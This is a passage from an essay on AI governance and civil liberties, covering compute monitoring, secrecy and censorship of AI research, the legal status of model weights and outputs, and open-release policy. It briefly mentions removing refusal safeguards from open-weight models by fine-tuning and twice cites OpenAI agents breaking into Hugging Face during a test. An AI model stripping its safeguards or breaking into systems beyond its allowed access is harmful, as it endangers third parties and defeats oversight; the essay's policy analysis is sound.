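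A defender of monitoring large data centres can answer that the largest companies benefit from better algorithms too. These companies will probably reach each dangerous ability first, so monitoring them would give everyone else some warning, and perhaps time to prepare defences. This is a good argument for monitoring large data centres now to gain time, but it does not by itself justify monitoring homes when that time runs out. Someone who judges measures only by expected value would find it hard to stop at data centres, because the chance of catastrophe that justified monitoring 40 buildings would be just as large when the danger had moved to 40 million computers.

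### Checking without seeing

In July 2025 Google began to store location histories on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer respond to warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Similarly, some researchers hope to design compute monitoring that gives a government the answer to one question without giving it a collection of data to search later. Bostrom's "structured transparency" has much the same aim.

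One tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour, without saying which is red. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red. A company might similarly prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing its code or data. Ansari places cryptographic proofs about training among the least mature of the proposed mechanisms.

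Secure hardware could do a similar job by physical means. In one design, called FlexHEG, a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It can compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job that the operator declared and report only whether they match. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it destroys the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test a version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic, citing an estimate that metering hardware on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, better algorithms might have made the limits that the hardware was meant to enforce much less useful.

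Until such tools exist, stronger verification usually means less privacy. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. With random re-running, repeating sixty jobs gives a 95% chance of catching an operator who has falsified 5% of the register. If only 0.1% of the entries are false, the verifier has to repeat about 3,000 jobs for the same chance. For each additional job, someone handles another customer's program and data.

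The trade-off can be avoided. Scher and Thiergart also propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires little data to pass between groups, but not to carry out a large training run efficiently, which requires a great deal. Inspectors would need physical access to check the wiring, but not access to anyone's code. Customers would keep their privacy but lose the freedom to use those chips for large training runs, including harmless ones.

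Privacy-preserving methods also work only for questions that someone can state exactly, such as whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ operations. The question of whether a model is dangerous is not yet exact enough. If dangerous training eventually became possible on a home computer, a secure processor inside it might report only that no forbidden training had taken place, keeping the owner's letters and photographs private. But the processor would also restrict the computer to programs approved by someone other than the owner.

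## Secrecy and censorship of AI research

If nobody discovered more efficient ways to train AI, governments could keep inspecting large data centres and leave home computers alone. Someone who cares mainly about privacy therefore has a reason to want certain discoveries kept secret, or never made. But secrecy restricts a different right, the freedom to do research and share the results.

The burden of secrecy depends on who decides to impose it and what happens to someone who refuses. Researchers can choose to withhold their own results. A funder can make secrecy a condition of a grant, and a scientist who objects can look for other funding, though there may be none. Disclosing classified information can be a crime, but classification mostly binds government employees and contractors, who accepted secrecy when they took the job. A legal ban on research or publication also binds people who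 never agreed to secrecy, such as a professor working out her own idea on a university computer.

### Secrecy among the physicists

Atomic scientists began withholding results before any government required it. In early 1939 Leo Szilard urged physicists in several countries not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring. Szilard had more success the following year. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how scientists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and relied instead on heavy water, of which they never had enough.

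A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he guessed that they were working on a bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy compulsory. In its current form, it treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless officials have released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A physicist with no government job could create a state secret by solving a problem on her own, and could commit a crime by sharing the solution if she had reason to believe that this would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

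Mark and Scher consider the Act a ready precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect AI secrets to be harder to keep. Someone who learns how to build an atomic bomb still needs materials that are very difficult to get, whereas people can start developing AI on their own computers. For the same reason, secrecy would matter more for AI than for bombs.

### Arguments and recipes

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that the state may not silence people for spreading false beliefs or for persuading others that a harmful act is worth doing, even if their speech causes harm. He reasoned that autonomous people have to judge for themselves what to believe and how to act, so they could not accept an authority that decided which arguments they could hear.

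Scanlon thought other harms could help justify restricting speech. He imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen out of petrol, table salt and urine. The state may stop him from handing out the recipe, just as it may stop him from handing out samples. The recipe gives people who already want to kill an easy way to do it, rather than persuading anyone to kill.

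An essay urging companies to build superintelligence is an argument, so on Scanlon's view the state may not ban it merely because it might convince a company, however badly that turns out. A paper that gives a tested procedure for making an AI model design a deadly germ, and instructions for growing it, is much closer to Scanlon's nerve gas recipe.

Most AI research resembles neither. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave its readers a means of doing something, so Scanlon's principle would have let a government count the harm it might lead to as a reason for censorship. But the government would still have had to show that the harm was likely and serious enough. Anyone with a kitchen could use the nerve gas recipe at once, and it has practically no harmless use. The transformer paper could lead to a catastrophe only after years of further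 research, enormous spending on chips and many decisions by other people. Meanwhile, readers used it to build better translation software and to predict the shapes of proteins.

A paper on general training methods is different from one on a specific weapon, but not always safer. A method that let people train an AI with an expert chemist's skill on a home computer could give them recipes for many weapons.

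Some papers give readers both a means of acting and a reason to act. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. The formulas in their paper helped engineers plan training runs and gave investors a reason to fund them. Under Scanlon's principle, a censor could cite the help to engineers as grounds for suppressing the paper, but not the encouragement to investors, although the encouragement may have done more to speed up AI.

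### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop speech before publication. If the state can only punish a publisher afterwards, the public at least sees what the government wanted to hide. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a state law that had allowed a judge to shut down a Minneapolis scandal sheet. The paper had accused officials of protecting gangsters, in viciously antisemitic terms. The Court still accepted that a government could stop someone from publishing the location of troops or the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

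In 1971 the US government tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused to block publication by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart, in an opinion that only one other justice joined, wrote that publication could be stopped only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan was stricter and would have allowed no restraint based on "surmise or conjecture".

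According to Mark and Scher, only one court has directly addressed information that is born secret. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland thought nuclear secrecy had left voters with no idea what weapons their governments were developing. The magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish it unchanged, and the government sued.

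Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, temporarily forbade publication of the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb in a basement by following the article, because it takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, by helping it avoid approaches that would fail. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers on the grounds that they were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons.

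Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would seriously infringe its rights, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. Wrongly letting it publish could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is close to the expected-value argument, except that Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be and said very little about how likely each was, so the same reasoning could justify silencing almost anyone if the feared outcome is bad enough.

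Scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* said that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and thought that other competent scientists might well work it out from public sources. A later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records that the defendants soon asked Warren to lift his order because "the secret is out". He refused. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine ran Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

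Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ever decided whether Warren was right. Nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, but this is only weak evidence against him, since a small risk usually doesn't materialize. The episode is better evidence that a court order against one magazine cannot protect a secret that several other people have already worked out.

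### A slow and disputed danger

Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research would be a classic prior restraint. Courts would presume it unconstitutional, and the government could overcome that presumption only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Whatever courts decide about model weights, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research, though perhaps the latter less strongly. They find no clear precedent for upholding a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Their doubts carry extra weight because they regard classification as sound policy.

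The government could most easily show that the damage is irreparable, since nobody can undo an extinction or make the world forget a published method. Immediacy would be harder to show, but Warren's decision might help. He called the damage from Morland's article immediate even though it would come from other countries building bombs somewhat sooner. A court that followed him could hold that publishing a dangerous training method does immediate damage because rivals can start using it the next day, even if disaster is years away.

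But Warren's experts all accepted that hydrogen bombs kill people, and were arguing about how much the article would help bomb-makers. With AI, experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is at all likely. Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that AI's destructive power, unlike the bomb's, had not yet been demonstrated. The Hugging Face break-in came later, but it falls far short of proving that a particular paper would cause mass death.

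The threat from a single paper is also rarely direct. Suppose that 10,000 papers published over a decade contribute equally to raising the chance of extinction from 9% to 10%. Each paper then adds one chance in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Someone who considered only expected value would suppress every paper that didn't do an enormous amount of good. But no judge could honestly find that any one of the papers was sure to hurt anybody.

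On the threshold view, the answer again depends on whether the state counts the papers separately or together. At a threshold of a million expected lives, the state may not suppress any single paper but may ban all 10,000. American courts normally assess the publication in front of them, so their test would protect each author even if the overall danger were real. A defender of a ban could reply that states regulate car exhaust even though no single car causes smog. The comparison has some force, but nobody has a right to emit exhaust comparable to the right to publish.

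### The bird flu papers

A government can also ask scientists to leave details out of what they publish. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people.

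In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions of papers on flu experiments without the details needed to repeat them. The board had no power to enforce this. The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full details only to people who needed them, but nobody found a workable one. In January 2012 flu researchers began a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which eventually lasted about a year.

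A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board read revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, and he applied for one under protest.

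Supporters of publication concluded that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. They also concluded that withholding the methods would have delayed useful research without keeping them secret for long. They stressed that ferrets infected through the air had not died, which early reports had obscured. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the government had set up the March meeting to produce the answer it wanted.

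This was a fairly good result for the scientists' freedom, since nobody went to prison and the delay lasted only months. But it was a weak defence against catastrophe, because the review began only after the teams had made the viruses and Fouchier had described his work at a conference. A similar request to journal editors would probably achieve less in AI, where researchers often post their papers online without waiting for a journal.

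The US government responded in March 2012 by having its agencies review certain kinds of dangerous biological research that they funded. Such a review can catch a problem before anyone does the experiment. But it depends on the government funding the work, and private companies pay for most of the research behind the largest AI models.

### Proposals to stop the research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. The ban would cover research on more efficient training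 methods and better AI chips. Governments could not assist or share prohibited research, and the draft expressly includes "teaching" and "publishing". Each country would have to create penalties strong enough to deter its researchers. An international body would decide which research was prohibited and could change the definition. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

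A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying such a ban. Some organisations and researchers would have to register their plans in advance and submit their results to inspectors before publishing them, which is prior restraint. Penalties could plausibly include prison. The paper deliberately leaves open which research would be illegal, though that is probably what scientists would most need to know. Scher estimates very roughly that criminalisation would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Some of that reduction would presumably be a chilling effect, with people giving up lawful work because it too closely resembled banned research.

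The Sanders-Casar bill is less explicit about research. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), mentions neither research papers nor teaching. But it includes prison terms for attempts to "circumvent" the ban, and a prosecutor might try to apply that to someone who publishes a way of training powerful models on ordinary computers.

The objection from academic freedom is that a ban on AI research would stop a professor who has harmed nobody from pursuing a question, and would also harm everyone who relies on her work, because science relies on strangers checking for mistakes. A ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. For example, researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, and the same technique made chatbots useful enough to sell. An official reviewing the early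 papers could reasonably have classified them as either safety research or prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that limits on chips will fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable, even if it is possible, and would rather restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do frontier research.

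A research ban would also require surveillance. Scher reports that developers worked out about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the researchers. The proposed methods include interviews, paid informers, sting operations and polygraphs, although Scher notes that scientists have not found polygraphs reliable for screening.

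Scher and colleagues also say their claim that research must stop is mainly descriptive. If they are right, a world that lets this research continue will eventually develop superintelligence. But a state that wants to justify imprisoning someone for publishing a proof needs a further argument that the danger is great enough to override her right to publish it.

Some scientists would accept limits willingly. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Cappelletti reports that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. They have the right to give up their own freedom to do this work, but not their colleagues'.

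Officials could abuse the power to decide which papers are too dangerous to publish. Scher warns that they could use some of his 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Secrecy would make such abuse harder to expose, because a scientist who believed that officials had wrongly banned her paper could not let the public read it and judge. Mark and Scher note that the American government often avoids prosecuting people who leak secrets, because a trial might reveal more of them, so courts seldom get to review what officials have classified.

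## Restrictions on releasing open models

A research paper describes how to do something, but readers still have to do it. Published model weights are a working system that people can use without understanding the research behind it. Someone who would never censor a paper might therefore still want to stop a company from releasing a dangerous open-weight model.

### What a company gives up by publishing weights

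If a company keeps its weights private and lets people use the model through a website, it can look for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with copies other people have downloaded. If researchers discover six months later that the model can help someone design a deadly germ, the company can release a safer version, but anyone who has the original can keep using it.

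Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can train it on examples of complying with dangerous requests until it stops refusing them. People trick closed models into complying too, but the company running the model can notice the trick and try to block it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties, cites Meta's report that people had downloaded its open Llama models over 100 million times by December 2023. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is willing to commit mass murder. If the same share of downloads went to such people, they would account for 100 of every 100 million. How much this matters depends on how much danger the model adds. The Center wants regulators to look at this marginal risk by comparing open models with closed models and existing technologies such as the internet.

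A ban on releasing weights could affect the liberties to publish a model, to run and modify it, and to receive what it produces. For example, a developer may want to publish his weights, a doctor may want to adapt them and run the model in her clinic so that patients' records never leave the building, and a student may want help with an essay. A closed chatbot would be enough for the student but not for the doctor, who needs the weights even though she doesn't want to publish anything.

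### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of strong encryption software much as it did weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper describing an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, along with its source code, the form in which people write and read programs. The State Department refused him permission to publish either, and he sued.

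In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for operating computers. According to Internet Library, the other judge in the majority saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

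Fletcher's decision is not binding precedent. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). That panel never ruled, because the government settled and let Bernstein publish.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export controls. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government had amended its rules in the meantime, so the court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the new rules were lawful. The decision binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

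In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hackers' magazine had posted a program online that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code. But it upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally. A developer who relied on these cases could therefore lose even if the court accepted that the code was speech.

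None of these cases involved model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota Law School argues that weights are much further from speech than source code is. In his view, people use weights to make a machine act. Programmers learn ideas by reading each other's source code, but even a skilled engineer can't learn anything by reading billions of numbers.

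Rozenshtein argues that model weights don't count as speech just because engineers can learn a lot about AI by studying them. He borrows a comparison from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If teaching something were enough, robbing a bank would also count as speech, because it is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. Rozenshtein allows that the First Amendment would apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation. The government could still stop the release if it had an important reason unrelated to the protester's message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

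Michel Paradis, a partner at the law firm Steptoe and a lecturer at Columbia Law School, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights encode a huge body of speech, and that its developers use editorial judgement in choosing that speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

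Paradis responds to the point about unreadable numbers by saying that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, yet the music on it is protected. He also argues that weights can encode a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

Mark and Scher, who work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and MIRI, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. Engineers write these algorithms in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with each other. Paradis would generally protect algorithms less than weights, because an algorithm mostly expresses how to do something. A legislator who regulated only one of the two to avoid First Amendment problems would therefore follow one theory and violate the other.

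Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and claim that the judges in *Bernstein* denied protection to object code. But Rozenshtein notes that the judges explicitly declined to rule on object code, so the case supports regulators less than Mark and Scher suggest.

The CD comparison also seems flawed, because a CD plays the performance that the musicians recorded, whereas a language model produces answers that nobody chose in advance. The Fox News example is better, since a law against models trained on Fox News would obviously be censorship. But a law against models that can help design a germ would apply equally to models trained on Fox News and models trained on MSNBC. This suggests that a court should care more about why the government wants to restrict weights than about what weights are.

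Paradis's argument also covers only language models. He assumes that a model of how proteins fold gets whatever protection scientific data gets. A specialised biology model might be more useful to a terrorist than a chatbot would be, and the case for treating it as speech would be weaker.

The government's purpose is central to a third article, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models either certify that they had reasonably ruled out extremely hazardous abilities or take precautions against misuse. A developer can't enforce precautions on copies that other people have downloaded, so the bill would have blocked some open releases. They argued that the bill regulated model weights for what the weights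 do and should face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction no greater than that interest needs.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare the bill to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even if protesters can't burn effigies for a while. They add that officials who rejected every certificate without reading it would fail even this lenient test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ruled on it.

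### Using a model and hearing its answers

Someone who has no right to publish weights could still have a right to use them. Rozenshtein concedes this, since the government can't ban a video game merely because the machine code that runs it isn't speech. He replies that most people don't need the weights because they use closed models or reach models through the cloud, which is true of the student but not of the doctor.

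Her claim has some support in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. Privacy strengthens her claim, because a chatbot company can record everything she asks, while a model on her own computer doesn't have to keep a record. But a right to read anything at home doesn't include a right to keep nerve gas there. The doctor's model is presumably much more like a book than like nerve gas, but a model that could guide an amateur through making a germ capable of causing a pandemic would be harder to classify.

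Peter Salib, who teaches at the University of Houston Law Center and advises the Center for AI Safety, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not the speech of anyone who has speech rights. AI systems themselves have no constitutional rights. The answers aren't the developer's speech, just as a child's remarks aren't her parents' speech, because the developer set out to make a system that could say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought of or would reject. They aren't the user's speech either, because the user asked a question to get something new. A company has speech rights only through the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company isn't either.

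Salib thinks the government's power should still have limits, because people have an interest in hearing things even when the speaker has no rights, and they use AI to edit and improve their own speech. He argues that courts should protect these interests, but with less demanding tests than they apply when the government restricts speech directly.

In *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, starts from the listener's rights instead. His best precedent is probably *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the post office withhold a magazine sent from communist China until the American addressee returned a card confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court held that even this small burden violated his rights. Barthold infers that Americans also have a right to receive information from a machine and judge it for themselves.

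Barthold anticipates the reply that people have a right only to the information that remains after the government regulates its source. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a bookseller criminally liable for an obscene book even if he didn't know what was in it. Booksellers would have protected themselves by stocking fewer books, which would have restricted what everyone could read. Barthold thinks rules on AI companies would have the same effect. He also argues, like Paradis, that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's rules.

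Salib and Barthold agree that listeners matter but disagree about how much. *Lamont* is awkward for Salib because the Court strongly protected the reader without relying on a speaker who had rights. But the law in that case singled out communist political propaganda. A court could follow *Lamont* when a government tries to stop a model from criticising the government, which Salib also thinks is unlawful, and still allow a rule against giving out working instructions for a chemical weapon.

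So far the courts have said little. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech at that early stage. The parties later settled.

Barthold discusses AI that wants to harm people only in a footnote, because he considers it too speculative to guide the law. He compares restricting AI on that basis to ending the freedom of the press in case a Bond villain secretly takes over every newspaper. The comparison doesn't cover a person who uses an obedient model to make a weapon.

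Even if Barthold is right about outputs, his argument supports open release only indirectly, because a ban on publishing weights would still let the student ask a closed chatbot almost anything. The right to receive information would support open release more strongly if a few companies controlled all the chatbots and refused to discuss the same topics.

### Permission before release

A government could require developers to get approval for each open release. Lawyers call this an administrative prior restraint because developers need an official's permission before they publish, though the official may well grant it. Courts accept such schemes more readily than outright bans if they include certain safeguards.

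The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. The court must then decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. In Maryland, the exhibitor had to start the court case. In the only reported appeal, the exhibitor waited four months for the first ruling and six months in total to win.

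Mark and Scher think an approval scheme for AI models could meet similar requirements and set clear standards for what officials may reject. But they want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. This fits poorly with *Freedman*, which puts the burden of proof on the government. Who bears that burden could decide the outcome, since nobody can prove that many advanced models are dangerous or that they are safe. A compromise would be to require developers to run the tests and hand over the results, and then require officials to justify any refusal in court.

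Deadlines are also a problem, because testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks, while a censor can watch a film in two hours. If officials miss a deadline under *Freedman*, the exhibitor may show the film, but a court can stop further screenings if it later finds the film unlawful. A developer who published weights after a missed deadline could never withdraw them.

The *Freedman* safeguards may not apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without providing those safeguards, because the permit rule applied regardless of a gathering's subject. Mark and Scher hope courts will see tests for dangerous behaviour in the same way. They contrast such tests with the refusal of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they admit that a test of whether a model will give instructions for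 making a biological weapon concerns the content of text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny.

This gives lawmakers an incentive to write broader rules. A ban on releasing any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute is easier to defend as neutral because it does not depend on content, but it would block many harmless models. A ban limited to models that give instructions for biological weapons would allow the release of almost all those harmless models, but it might have to meet a stricter legal test.

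Mark and Scher think the government could pass even strict scrutiny, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to foreign organisations it had designated as terrorist, without requiring it to show that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect this precedent to help with rules about biological weapons, though some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract. But the precedent is not a close fit, because the group planned to work directly with the organisations, whereas a developer who posts weights online isn't working with any terrorist and may not know that one has downloaded them.

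### Concentrated power and imposed risk

The moral case for openness doesn't depend on whether weights are speech. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that closing models would put too much power in too few hands. He reasons that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never be used for harm, just as nobody could make a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. Developers could therefore prevent misuse only by keeping the full model from the public and offering a restricted service. But in his view, people with the full model could retrain it, study it and use it to build better models, increasing their lead over everyone else.

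Howard expects that if access to powerful models is limited, the rich will train their own and the unscrupulous will steal them, since weights are easy to copy. Large companies, governments and thieves would then have the most powerful technology, and ordinary people would have only the restricted version. He would rather give everyone access and trust the well-meaning majority to find defences. He would regulate harmful uses instead of the models themselves, and protect sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA.

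The Center for Democracy & Technology makes a more modest case for open models, arguing that they spread power, speed up innovation and let outsiders inspect the models they use. If many employers screen applicants with the same closed model, a quirk in it could shut one person out of all those jobs. Companies that build on closed models also complained to the Center that frequent changes to the models made it hard to keep their own products stable. The Center concedes that open software can help large firms, as Google's open Android system has helped Google.

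That concession matters for Howard's argument because a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with published weights than a doctor with one computer. Openness narrows the gap in power without closing it. His confidence in the majority also depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. If one person with a model could start a pandemic, it would help little that millions of kind people had the same model. Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because only use causes harm. But development includes testing, which means running the model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

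Critics of open release can also reply that a developer who publishes dangerous weights exposes everyone to a risk they never accepted, even if he sincerely believes the benefits are greater. If he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that his model will lead to an attack that kills a million people, he is imposing 100 expected deaths on strangers. He is more like Scanlon's inventor handing out a nerve gas recipe than an author defending an unpopular opinion.

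The critics' complaint is better understood as one about who decides than as a demand that everybody consent to every risk, which would rule out driving. Drivers follow common rules on speed and brakes, whereas a developer in a country without rules on releasing models decides alone. Suppose ten developers have similar models that are too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 90% chance of realising this. The chance that at least one of them fails to realise it and publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

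Howard could answer that companies with closed models also impose risks that nobody accepted, including the risk that they become too powerful. That seems fair, so an appeal to consent can't settle the matter alone. But a government that blocks a release by mistake can allow it a year later, whereas it can't reverse a release. Howard would reply that people who have become powerful enough may never permit the release. The critics' argument therefore supports a public decision about the most dangerous releases, made by a body that the leading companies don't control.

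### The lag between open and closed models

How much a restriction achieves depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months. A December 2025 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a range of roughly four to eight months. These estimates predate the models released in 2026, and the lag varies with the test used to measure it.

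Open models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months, so releasing one seldom gives the world an entirely new ability. It usually removes the controls on an ability that some company already offers as a service. The marginal risk then depends on how well those controls were working. The lag also gives regulators a warning, because if the best closed model can help an amateur make a pathogen, they can assume an open one will soon be able to. But a few months is not long to prepare vaccines or secure every DNA printer.

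A short lag also limits what one refusal can achieve. If the courts took six months to review it, as in the Maryland appeal, another developer might publish an equally capable model before they ruled. If that developer were in China, American law couldn't stop the release, and the US government could only forbid Americans to download the weights. Such a ban would inconvenience the doctor more than a terrorist abroad, and a court might think it resembled the law in *Lamont*.

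Even a worldwide ban on open releases would eventually stop working, because people could train similar models themselves. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million in 2023. If the cost of matching such a model fell by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for computation, it would be about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. To keep dangerous models out of private hands for longer, governments would have to control who may train them.

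## Licensing developers before they have done wrong

A government that controls who may train dangerous models will sometimes stop a company that has harmed nobody from training one. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examined this kind of coercion, which is meant to prevent future harm rather than respond to a past wrong. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but argue that it must also respect them as agents who can decide not to do wrong. They conclude that prevention, like punishment, needs its own limits.

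### Punishment, detention and permission

A state can act early by punishing preparation. In Britain, a man who buys chemicals to make a bomb for a terrorist attack can get a life sentence before he has mixed anything. Prosecutors have to prove what he did and what he intended, and he could have avoided punishment by not buying the chemicals.

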